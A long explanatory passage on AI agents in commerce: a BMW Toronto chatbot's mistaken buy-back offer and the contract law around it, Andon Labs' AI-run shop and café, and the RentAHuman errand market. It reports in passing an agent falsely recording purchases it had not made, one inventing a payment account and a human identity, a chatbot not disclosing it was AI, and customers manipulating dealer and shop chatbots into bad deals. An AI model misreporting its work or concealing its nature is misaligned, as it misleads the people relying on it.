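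So far, few buyers complete the whole process online. In *When a Car Dealership Chatbot Makes Promises the Seller Won't Keep*, Kern cites a 2025 survey by the market research firm Cox Automotive in which 37% of recent buyers wanted to finalise the price online and 19% did. Kern also cites another Cox study, in which 83% of dealers acknowledged that customers often repeat steps in the showroom because their online data doesn't carry over reliably. Dealers' software is often designed to bring customers to the showroom. *Details of integration involving inride's Trade Agent AI and ACV's ClearCar* (Zulovich, 2026) describes an agent that texts car owners a trade-in value, answers their objections, asks about the car's condition and books an appointment. The dealer's employees then complete the deal in person at the appointment.

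### The BMW buy-back in Toronto

That appointment lets the dealer correct a wrong price before paying it. In June 2026, a Toronto dealership tried to correct one a little earlier, by phone, but the customer considered the deal done.

Zack Giacomelli bought a used 2021 BMW X3 from BMW Toronto in 2023. While it was back at the dealership for major repairs, he asked whether the dealer would buy it back. He received a text from "Quinn from BMW Toronto". He didn't know Quinn was a chatbot, and according to Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price*, Quinn never told him.

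All the accounts rely on reporting by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, and they agree on most of the sequence. The chatbot, Quinn, offered Giacomelli C$27,162.79, exactly what he owed on his car loan. The texts described the deal as "no money owing, and no cash back", according to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*. Giacomelli asked for either $28,000 or $28,500, depending on the account, and Quinn replied that this sounded reasonable. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* reports that Quinn also said "the team" would consider the figure. Quinn then proposed to "lock in today at 3:30". Moments later, a salesperson phoned to withdraw the offer and said the car was worth $20,000 at most to the dealership.

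After CBC called, the dealership reinstated the offer of $27,162.79, and Giacomelli accepted it. The dealership bore the loss of about $7,000.

The sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, blamed a human miscommunication. Quinn was supposed to pass on offers that employees had worked out, but something an employee did caused it to mistake the loan balance for the offer. None of the accounts mentions that the offer depended on an inspection. This is odd, because the car was at the dealership, where mechanics were working on the faults that reduced its value. Nobody had made the price Quinn quoted depend on what those mechanics knew.

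The title of The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, which converts the loss into US dollars, overstates what happened, because no court or regulator forced the dealer to do anything. OMVIC (2026), Ontario's car dealer regulator, says it cannot order refunds, repairs or contract cancellations, and can only help the parties reach a voluntary solution. If the dealership had refused, Giacomelli would have had to sue, and the outcome would have depended on whether Quinn's texts had created a contract.

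### When a chatbot's offer binds the dealer

A party cannot escape a contract just because a machine wrote the texts. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute adopted by every American state except New York, covers both kinds of deal in this section. Two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did, and an electronic agent can also form one with a person, as in Giacomelli's case. The act defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to act or respond without a person's review, which fits Quinn. In New York, where the cargo bicycle changes hands, a federal statute similarly recognises contracts made by electronic agents, provided that the law attributes the program's action to the party who would be bound. Ontario, where Giacomelli lives, also allows contracts to be formed through electronic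 agents.

Section 14 provides only that a contract *may* be formed, and leaves its terms to ordinary contract law. It doesn't determine whether a particular text message was an offer or a rough estimate. Courts decide that by asking what a reasonable person in the customer's position would have understood.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law went further in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which has legal force only where a country adopts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The developer of the model therefore isn't a party to the car sale just because its software wrote the messages. As an exception, one side cannot rely on an action by the other side's system if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the first side knew or should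 have known this.

The car press cited a Canadian decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), against BMW Toronto. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But according to a page on the airline's website, the discount wasn't available after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this because a chatbot is "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and it saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

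The decision doesn't establish that Canadian law would have held BMW Toronto to Quinn's offer, although Jalopnik reads it that way. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind courts, least of all in another province. More importantly, Moffatt won because the airline had been careless in what it told him (negligent misrepresentation), not because the chatbot had made a contract. Such a claim compensates people for what they lose by relying on a false statement. Moffatt had already bought his tickets, but Giacomelli learned the truth within hours and still had his car. Unless he had committed to something in the meantime, such as a replacement car, he had lost very little by believing Quinn. He would have needed a contract to get the extra $7,000.

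### The dealer's defences

BMW Toronto would have had a weak argument that Quinn had no authority to make its own offers. A business that presents someone to customers as its representative is usually bound by what that person appears to have authority to do, whatever its internal instructions say. Quinn used the dealership's name, discussed the price and booked the appointment, and Giacomelli had no way to know that it was only supposed to relay figures. Software can't be an agent in the traditional legal sense because it isn't a person, but that doesn't help the dealer, since the texts then count as the dealership's own.

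Mistake is a more promising defence, but only if the other side knew of the error or should have. In *Chwee Kin Keong v. Digilandmall.com*, a Singapore case decided in 2004 and upheld in 2005, a website accidentally offered laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66. Six buyers ordered more than 1,600 of them, and the courts held there was no contract because the buyers must have realised the price was wrong. Jalopnik mentions a customer who tricked a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell a large SUV for $1, and the same reasoning would defeat any attempt to enforce that deal.

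Quinn's offer was about 36% above the dealer's own figure. That was a bad price for the dealer, but it would not have seemed absurd to a customer who had paid a dealer's retail price for the same car three years before. The best evidence against Giacomelli is that the offer matched his loan balance to the cent, which might have made a suspicious person wonder where the number came from. But an offer to take the car and clear the loan is sensible, and the texts described it that way. The model law's exception for surprises would fail for the same reason, since Giacomelli had no cause to think the dealer would be surprised.

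An obvious mistake is harder to define when software acts for both sides and nobody sees the price. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), which came before Singapore's Court of Appeal, two parties' programs had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority asked what the programmer knew or believed when he wrote the program that profited, and since he had not set out to exploit an error, the defence of mistake failed. That test works for a program that only follows rules its author wrote, but it fits a language model badly because nobody decided in advance how the model would respond to a suspiciously good offer. A court might look instead at what the user had told the model to do, or at whether the user saw the price before signing.

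The reports mention no appraisal or inspection condition on Quinn's figure. If Quinn had written "subject to appraisal by our staff", a court could well have read the figure as an estimate, and the dealer could have named a lower price at 3:30. In Kern's article, Ray Shefska of CarEdge advises buyers to ask about such conditions and to treat any figure from a chatbot as preliminary until an employee confirms it in writing. His advice is sound, though his company sells an alternative to dealers' chatbots. A condition that the car pass an inspection would have helped the dealer less, because it would only have allowed a lower price for a fault that the inspection found, and this price was wrong because of a mix-up over a loan. Canadian contract law also requires parties to perform their contracts honestly, so the dealer could not have invented a fault to escape the deal.

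The dealer's best argument is that a counteroffer rejects the original offer and ends it, a rule of traditional contract law that has nothing to do with AI. In the English case *Hyde v. Wrench* (1840), a seller offered his farm for £1,000 and refused the buyer's counteroffer of £950. The buyer then tried to accept at £1,000, but the court found no contract. Giacomelli may have ended the offer of $27,162.79 in the same way when he asked for $28,000 or more, although Jalopnik assumes that he could still accept it. If Quinn only promised that the team would consider Giacomelli's figure, nobody had accepted anything when the salesperson called, and the dealership was free to withdraw.

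A lawyer consulted by CBC disagreed, according to The Drive. Because Quinn had set a time to lock in the deal, the lawyer thought it reasonable to believe that the two sides had already agreed. But that doesn't settle which price they had agreed on. Giacomelli could argue that he was only asking if the dealer might pay more, which wouldn't end the original offer, or that Quinn's proposal to meet renewed that offer. A court could have ruled for either side, and the case would have cost the dealership a good part of the $7,000.

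BMW Toronto has since decided that only employees will present buy-back offers, and that it will make clear to customers when they are dealing with AI. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) proposes a similar rule for the whole trade. A chatbot may answer routine questions and book appointments with little supervision, but a person should approve anything that commits the dealership's money. The article also notes that used-car managers overpay and miss damage too, so approval won't make every price right. But an employee will have seen the figure before the customer can rely on it, and if the car is already in the dealership's workshop, that employee can inspect it.

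## A shop and a café managed by AI and staffed by people

After its chatbot's mistake, BMW Toronto decided that only employees would present buy-back offers. By contrast, in two small businesses that opened in April 2026, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, AI agents choose the stock, set the prices and place the orders, and employees do what the agents ask. Andon Labs, the start-up behind both, first tried the idea with Anthropic on an office fridge.

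### Project Vend

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius chose what to sell, set prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers on Slack. When it needed physical help, it wrote to Andon Labs, whose staff came to restock the shop. Andon Labs was also the wholesaler, though Claudius hadn't been told this.

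Claudius lost money, mostly through poor judgement. According to Anthropic, it passed up $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and gave discounts to customers who pressed for them. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Being physically present in the shop might not have helped, since Claudius kept charging $3 for a Coke Zero even after a customer pointed out that the same drink was free in the staff fridge next to it.

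Claudius's oddest failure began on 31 March 2025, when it invented a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees reminded it that it had no body, and it eventually returned to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, and it had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but these were more realistic, and weeks with losses mostly disappeared. A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it shared many of Claudius's blind spots because it ran on the same model.

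People still delivered the goods, filled the shelves and helped the agents out of awkward deals with customers. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although it could not identify them. Wall Street Journal reporters who tested the system in their newsroom talked it into giving goods away and ordering a PlayStation and live fish, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

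Anthropic kept one important control in the second phase by giving Claudius no way to pay suppliers, so a person saw every purchase before it happened.

### A lease and a credit card

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and internet access, with instructions to open a store and make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, set the opening hours, chose the stock, hired the staff and commissioned a muralist. The shop, Andon Market, sells books, candles, prints and games.

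The founders told Good Morning America that they only observed the hiring. They watched Luna turn down applicants who understood AI well because those applicants had no retail experience, which was a sensible choice for a shop. The founders would have considered them good fits.

The Stockholm café opened on 18 April with a budget of $21,000, according to Business Today (2026), and is managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona set up the electricity and internet, secured permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. It also held phone interviews with the baristas, who make the coffee, serve the customers and receive Mona's instructions through Slack. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, joked that "there's no API for a coffee maker,"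 meaning that software has no standard way to operate one.

### One can of soda

When the San Francisco shop stocks root beer, for example, Luna chooses the product, negotiates with the supplier and orders it by credit card, according to NBC News. Luna also tracks the delivery and writes to the supplier if something goes wrong. The security cameras may show a box arriving, but an employee has to take it in, open it and put the cans in the fridge.

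That employee also inspects the goods on behalf of Andon Labs, the legal buyer. If the box is two cans short or half the cans are dented, Luna can demand a refund, but only after somebody tells it or sends a photo.

A reporter from the local news site SFGate bought such a can in September, according to an account quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter took the can from the fridge to the counter, but Felix, the clerk, wasn't allowed to sell it and told the reporter to pick up a telephone. Luna answered, misheard the brand name Olipop and said the shop didn't sell lollipops. After the reporter explained, Luna entered the sale, and the reporter tapped a card to pay.

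The reporter found this slower than buying the can from Felix, who was standing there. Taking a payment is among the easiest parts of shopkeeping to automate, and ordinary self-checkouts already do it. Felix still did the unpacking and shelving, the work an automated shop would most need to replace.

Andon Labs has usually paid for the stock before a customer buys it, so it bears the loss on anything unsold. But *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's blog written in Luna's name, mentions consignment deals, in which the maker normally owns the goods until a customer buys them and gets back any that are unsold.

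### Eggs, tomatoes and gloves

In the first week of stocking the café, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of what followed. The baristas told Mona they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the baristas said the eggs would probably explode.

Mona seems to have ordered the eggs without information about the kitchen equipment. A list would have been enough to prevent the mistake, without any need to see the kitchen. Suggesting the oven, which wouldn't have worked, was a separate mistake, because by then Mona had that information. The staff gave quick, correct feedback, but only after the purchase. The café probably lost about $50, at Swedish egg prices. It would have had no grounds to reject the eggs, which were exactly what Mona had ordered, just as the man in Project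 Deal had no grounds to reject his second snowboard.

The tomato order is a clearer case of bad planning. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. Canned tomatoes keep longer, but they are too soft and wet for a fresh sandwich. The usual solution would have been smaller, more frequent deliveries. The baristas eventually put Mona's stranger purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame".

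Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits. Hanna Petersson, of Andon Labs' technical staff, blames the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. When an old order drops out of the window, Mona may order the same thing again. A stock record would mostly fix this, but staff would have to count how many napkins are left, since invoices show only how many arrived.

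A barista who changes gloves ten times a day would use up 3,000 in five months, so that quantity is less absurd than it sounds. By November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, so at one napkin per purchase, the 6,000 napkins would last more than a year and a half.

Mistakes in ordering bread did more damage to the business. On some days Mona ordered too much, and on others it missed the wholesaler's deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. A calendar could prevent the missed deadlines. Ordering the right amount is harder, because it depends on how many loaves were left over the day before, and the baristas are the ones who see them.

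Luna made similar mistakes in San Francisco. It bought too many candles, according to the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), and failed to schedule any employees for three days, according to ABC7 News' *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*. The scheduling failure had nothing to do with Luna's lack of a body, because a staff rota is a document. How many candles are too many is partly a matter of taste, and the feedback that counts is whether customers buy them.

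One recurring error comes from Luna's inability to touch things. In photos of the shop floor, Luna repeatedly mistakes a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asks the clerk to remove it. Anyone in the shop could check by trying to pick it up. The clerk told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that he sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

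A false record can be worse than a missing one. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, which about 25 Fortune journalists asked to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo couldn't keep up with the simultaneous requests and noted that it had obtained items when it hadn't. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time. Until then, anyone who relied on Vendo's notes would have believed that some of the goods were already there.

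Avoiding most of these errors didn't require a body, and newer models with better records will probably make fewer of them. The staff were useful mainly for noticing errors, since the eggs and tins ended up in front of them. They could have caught many of the errors before the café paid. A barista could read a draft order and strike out the eggs in about a minute, which would cost very little compared with a wasted delivery. But this check would reduce the autonomy that Andon Labs set out to test.

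### Late for 17 of 23 shifts

The best-documented decision in either business is the dismissal of a shop employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. SFGate also reports that the employee left the shop unattended and charged snacks to the store's card.

Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training over several months. It had also written an attendance policy, but it lost track of it and took no further action. According to Stan, Andon Labs then stepped in and asked Luna to search its records for its own rules and to consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

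Lukas Petersson thought a human boss would have dismissed the employee much sooner. Because of the delay, Andon Labs paid wages for hours when nobody was minding the shop, though it hasn't published a figure. The employee also got more chances than most shops would have given.

Luna recommended firing the employee, but Andon Labs prompted the recommendation, checked it and had the legal power to act on it. The company would also have been the defendant if the employee had sued. In a blog post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs called this the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human, which overstates Luna's role.

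### Who answers for the business

Lukas Petersson says the shop and the café have human workers but no human decision-makers. The shop's website goes further, calling Andon Market "San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique" and attributing a motto to "Luna, Owner". Luna told Sherwood News that it owns and operates the store, with a board of advisers at Andon Labs.

Luna and Mona can't own property, sign leases or employ anyone, because neither Californian nor Swedish law allows software to do so. Andon Labs signed the leases for both businesses and formally employs the shop's staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. A company must also repay the issuer for purchases on the corporate card. Mona applied for the café's permits, but European food law makes a person or company responsible for the café's hygiene, so inspectors couldn't fine Mona if a customer got food poisoning.

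Sweden's labour protection authorities have checked the café once, and according to Petersson it passed. This is good evidence that people can work there in acceptable conditions. But it doesn't show that the authorities consider an AI model fit to be an employer, since any order to improve conditions would have gone to the company.

Petersson's claim is closest to the truth for everyday decisions about stock, prices and suppliers. It is weaker for staffing, where the company intervened in the dismissal, and for the shop floor, where Felix told IEEE Spectrum he almost felt he was running the shop himself while the AI kept a checklist. Luna resembles a branch manager with wide discretion and owners who rarely visit, but the founders make the most important decision, which is whether to keep funding a shop that loses money.

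The arrangement also protects everyone else from the agents' mistakes. Suppliers get paid even when the agents order useless goods, and staff get their wages even when there are no customers. Andon Labs says no employee's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. A business with no person or company behind it would struggle to find a landlord, a bank or a barista, because none of them could recover what it owed them.

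### Sales and losses

KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that, soon after the shop opened, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The shop missed that target, and by mid-September monitors there showed that $60,000 of the original $100,000 remained. SFGate reported that revenue was far below the cost of tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge for their models.

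The true loss was probably larger. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month comes to $37,500, which is nearly the whole fall and leaves almost nothing for wages, stock, decoration and tokens. Unless sales were much better than visitors describe, the monitors must have left out some of these costs. When IEEE Spectrum interviewed Felix an hour into a shift, two customers had come in. Neither had bought anything, though both took free pins and stickers.

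The café had a busier start, taking more than $5,700, or over $200 a day, by the second week of May. By then, less than $5,000 of its budget was left. The Associated Press report carried by PBS suggests that most of the spending went on set-up costs. Landymore blames needless supplies, but that is unlikely because gloves, napkins and eggs in those quantities cost hundreds of dollars, not thousands.

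Business then declined. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that on most days in the autumn the café logged fewer than ten purchases, and that on many of those days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. Cheaper tokens wouldn't make the café profitable without more customers, because ten purchases at a generous $10 each bring in $100, which is less than it costs to employ one barista for a full day in Sweden.

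It is hard to tell how much of this is the agents' fault. Many new cafés and gift shops fail under human managers, and Andon Labs didn't open a comparison shop run by a person. Still, Luna chose a product range that several visitors found useless, and Mona ran out of bread. Publicity also distorts the sales figures, since some early customers came to see the AI rather than to shop and had less reason to return.

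Both businesses were still operating late in the year. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August but had moved to the much stronger Claude Fable 5.2 by 2 December, when KQED published *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026). No results from the change are public yet. KQED's photo of the shop's iPad shows an unexplained figure of $26,247.21. If that is the remaining balance, the shop had lost another $34,000 in less than three months and at that rate would run out of money early in 2027, with more than two years left on its lease.

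An owner who depended on the shop's income would probably have closed it by now, but Andon Labs also gets research data and a great deal of press from it. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing. The founders say they want to show people what AI can do and let them decide whether they want it. The shop can serve both purposes, particularly since September, when Andon Labs began offering other companies Pion, the platform it uses to run these businesses. A Pion customer that hands over a real shop will have to pay for purchases like the eggs.

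## AI agents that hire people for errands

Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to hire strangers through RentAHuman, a website that Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani built so that agents could find, book and pay people for jobs in the physical world. An agent could use it to have a parcel collected in a city where its principal knows nobody. The clerk in Luna's shop, by contrast, works regular shifts and is paid by Andon Labs.

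Software could hire people as early as 2005, when Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, which let programs send small online tasks to thousands of workers. Amazon announced that it would close the service on 30 September 2026. RentAHuman's workers can also go somewhere and pick something up. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles on its homepage, but creating a profile is free, so that number is a poor measure of how much work there is.

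### Collecting a parcel for $40

In the site's first week, someone offered $40 for picking up a package from a post office in downtown San Francisco. Thirty people applied, but the task was still open two days later, Wilkins reports in *New Site Lets AI Rent Human Bodies*. Suppose an AI agent had posted the task and chosen one of the applicants.

The agent would connect to the site through a REST API, a set of commands that programs send over the web, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. It could then search for people by skill, place and hourly rate and book one directly, or post a task, which the site calls a bounty, and wait for applications. The post gives the place, the fee and the proof required. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman* (2026), an outside profile of the interface, also lists controls on what an agent can spend.

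The poster can cheat at this stage by sending someone to collect a parcel the poster has no right to. The US Postal Inspection Service has long warned about reshipping scams, in which criminals recruit people to receive and forward goods bought with stolen cards. Applicants can also lie about themselves. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026) reports that the site sells verified accounts for $9.99 a month, but confirming an applicant's identity doesn't establish that they are honest.

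The poster then pays the $40 by card or with a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, and the site holds it in escrow. This assures the worker that the fee exists, but it doesn't protect the parcel. If the box contains a $500 phone, a dishonest worker could keep it and forfeit the $40. The agent could demand a $500 deposit, but few people who run errands for $40 would put up that much, and those who did would have to trust the poster not to claim falsely that the parcel never came.

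A clerk at an American post office will normally ask for the worker's identification and the addressee's written permission. The clerk therefore learns who the worker is, but perhaps neither of them knows who the agent works for.

Which side can cheat depends on what triggers the payment. If a photo of the parcel outside the post office is enough, the worker can take the fee and keep the parcel. If the agent pays only after delivery, whoever posted the job can take the parcel and then reject the proof. A one-time code would work better than either. The recipient would read it out when the worker arrives with the parcel, and the worker would hand the parcel over only after the code had released the $40.

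Under RentAHuman's standard procedure, the worker uploads proof of completion, the poster checks it against the task, and the poster's approval releases the payment. According to Becher, the agent can check the proof itself and trigger the payment automatically.

### What 303 tasks show

The best early evidence on the site comes from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026). On 20 February, the researchers downloaded all 303 tasks that the site showed publicly. The median price was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the tasks paid under $10. One task was to meet a man at the door of a Barcelona venue at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Another paid $10 for a photo of a glacier with its GPS position. Most tasks, however, could be done from anywhere. The researchers judged that some tasks served fraud, impersonation or other abuse.

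Of the 303 tasks, 99 were posted through programmatic channels, meaning interfaces meant for software: 52 through the REST API and 47 through MCP. An AI did not necessarily decide to post these tasks. A person can write a short script that posts 20 tasks from a spreadsheet, or ask a chatbot to post one and approve the wording first. The count also misses agents that operate a web browser, because they look like human visitors. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore call this share a lower bound. That is reasonable for automated posting, but the number of tasks that agents posted on their own initiative could be well below 99.

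Some of the posts do look automatic. One account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds, which is consistent with either a script or an agent. Another system offered to pay people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. Some of its posts gave 127.0.0.1 as the address for submitting the answer. That address always refers to the computer using it, so a worker's answer would have gone to their own machine. Probably nobody read those posts before they went out. An agent could also have made the call, since Mona, the agent in Stockholm, interviews baristas by phone.

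| Status on 20 February 2026 | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 168 | 55% |
| Partially filled | 9 | 3% |
| Assigned | 39 | 13% |
| Completed | 37 | 12% |
| Cancelled | 50 | 17% |

Of the 37 tasks marked "completed", 35 showed no filled place, so the site had no record of a worker on them. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that posters take applicants' work and close the task without accepting anyone. Some may do that, but a poster who lost interest, hired someone by email or ran into a bug would leave the same record, and Becher reports that the founders were sorting out payment errors by hand at the time. The "completed" label is therefore poor evidence that anyone did the work. Only two of the 303 tasks were marked "completed" and had a filled place, and their records don't establish that the worker was paid.

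The status table is the most reliable part of the paper, because its five categories add up to 303 and its percentages are correct. Several other totals conflict. The number of applications is 50,953 in the text but 29,953 in a table. The text also says that 295 of the 303 tasks were filled or partially filled, which can't be true if 168 were open. The 295 seems to be the number of places filled out of 12,049 offered. That would be a fill rate of 2.4%, but another table gives 0.8%. The paper also reports that 14 tasks, or 8.3%, required someone on site, but 14 is 4.6% of 303. It is 8.3% of the 168 open tasks, which may be where the figure came from.

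The homepage advertised 12,049 "total bounties" on the same day, exactly matching the number of places, so the company was apparently counting places instead of tasks. A single post that wanted 500 people to follow a social media account would have counted as 500 bounties. Tani told Becher in March that workers had fulfilled upwards of 5,500 jobs. If she counted the same way, a dozen large social media campaigns could account for all of them.

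These data cover two weeks, and more than half of the tasks date from launch week. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, cautions that researchers need to repeat the measurement on other platforms and at other times before generalising from it.

### Who got paid

Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, offered his services on RentAHuman in February for as little as $5 an hour. His account also ran as Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). No agent contacted him, so he applied for jobs himself. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* summarises what followed. He never heard back about a $10 job to listen to a podcast and post about it. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic, and when he hesitated it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. He then agreed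 to put up flyers for 50 cents each and took a cab to collect them. His contact changed the meeting place on the way, and when he arrived he had nothing to collect, like the keyboard buyer in Toronto, because the flyers weren't ready.

One of the two researchers was also unsuccessful with a test task, which was to follow an Instagram page and send a screenshot. Nobody accepted the application or paid, though the poster still gained a follower. This was only one attempt, and the researcher did the work before anyone had hired them, so the site's escrow was never used.

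Some people did receive money, or said they had. Gizmodo's *Rent-a-Human Site Lets AI Agents Hire an IRL Set of Opposable Thumbs* found one, the head of a start-up, whose job had been to check some computer files. The site's most popular task at the time, holding up a sign to advertise an AI company, was a contest that paid only three entrants. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions a more useful errand, in which an agent helping to run a convention detected that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. An agent with access to stock figures could plausibly make this kind of purchase every day.

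The company has since listed more ambitious work on the *RentAHuman* page of Y Combinator, which invested in it in spring 2026: data collection for AI and robotics companies, photography in shops, supply pickups, and an AI-managed laundromat. The laundromat would be a good test because the same jobs recur every day and customers notice if nobody does them. But the company gives no results from it, and no count of tasks that workers finished and were paid for.

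Liteplo's profile on the same page claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of the launch. Recurring revenue normally means subscriptions rather than commission on errands, and about 2,000 verified accounts at $9.99 each would produce that sum. If the revenue did come from those subscriptions, people looking for work provided the site's first steady income.

There seems to be no independent evidence from the second half of 2026 of an AI agent commissioning a paid errand on its own. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) reports one payment. Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist, posted a task for someone to stand in a square in central Budapest with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job". The person who held the sign for two hours received $70, but it was Weiler who had hired them. In Porto, someone completed a €9 task to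 walk in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and film it, but the article doesn't confirm the payment or identify who posted the task. Liteplo told reporters that people who run or use agents post most of the tasks.

### What a photograph tells an agent that wasn't there

The buyer of the cargo bicycle could have her agent use such a market to offer $25 to anyone in Buffalo who would go and look at the bicycle before she pays $1,200 for it. A stranger applies, and an hour later uploads a photograph of a cargo bicycle with an intact frame.

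The photograph alone proves very little. It might show another bicycle of the same model, or the right one before the crash, and it can't show how the brakes feel. The stranger might even be the seller, who lives closest to the bicycle and could apply under another name.

According to Becher, the site addresses this with "proof of presence", a photo with a cryptographic timestamp or a location attached. For a cryptographic timestamp, a trusted service signs a digital fingerprint of the file together with the time. This proves that the file existed by then, but the photo could be much older. To rule that out, the agent can choose a random word after hiring the worker and ask for a photo of the word on a piece of paper next to the serial number. Unless someone edited the image, the worker must have taken the photo after the agent sent the word and before the service signed the file. A location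 tag is weaker evidence because it comes from a phone that the worker controls.

Photographs are especially bad at proving that something is absent. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer's commentary, describes one task in which a worker checks whether a shop's address exists. If there is no shop, an honest worker will send a picture of a wall or an empty lot, but a dishonest worker could send such a picture without leaving home.

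Better evidence comes from someone with no stake in the fee. The post office's scan shows that somebody collected the parcel, regardless of what the worker uploads. For a public fact, such as whether a shop is open, the agent can hire two strangers separately and compare their answers. This raises the price from $25 to $50 and fails if one person controls both profiles. It also doesn't work for collecting a parcel, because only one of them can collect it.

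An agent could also demand live video and continuous location tracking. That would be stronger proof, but it is a lot of surveillance for a worker to accept for $25. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* treats authenticating workers' evidence without invasive monitoring as an open research problem for the market. CarbonSkills, a small rival in private testing, requires only a single GPS-tagged photo.

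In *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like...*, Wilkins describes an errand in March that shows how a worker's proof can differ from what the agent expects. An agent called Lobsty Klawfman hired Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez, of Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, to release a lobster into the sea for $270. He posted a picture of the lobster in a plastic tub, then photos of the release. The agent complained in public that they had agreed on video, and he then posted underwater footage of the lobster on the seabed.

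The agent couldn't process photos or video, so its anonymous operators told it what they showed, including that the footage missed the moment of release. Many current models can look at images themselves, but they couldn't see a moment that wasn't filmed either. That gap hardly matters when a lobster is in a tub in one picture and on the seabed in the next, but a worker who films a sealed parcel at the post office and again at the door could have emptied it in between.

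### When the two sides disagree

Vazquez Alvarez, who rescued the lobster, also said that he had worked for two days and not been paid. The agent had announced that the $270 was released from escrow. Its operators said they had sent the money but that something might have gone wrong, since the site "barely works for human users." Vazquez Alvarez didn't answer Wilkins's request for comment, so it is unclear whether the money arrived. The release notice doesn't prove that he received it; only his bank or wallet records could show that.

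On RentAHuman, the poster who owes the money also decides whether the work is good enough, and the homepage mentions no way to appeal. Glama, a directory of tools for AI agents, lists a similar market in Russia where the poster's software can approve a result, send it back for revision or reject it. On KlawWorker, another small market, workers can ask the staff to review an agent's rejection. The staff look at the job's requirements, the work and the messages, and can pay the worker, refund the poster or split the money. Their decision is binding.

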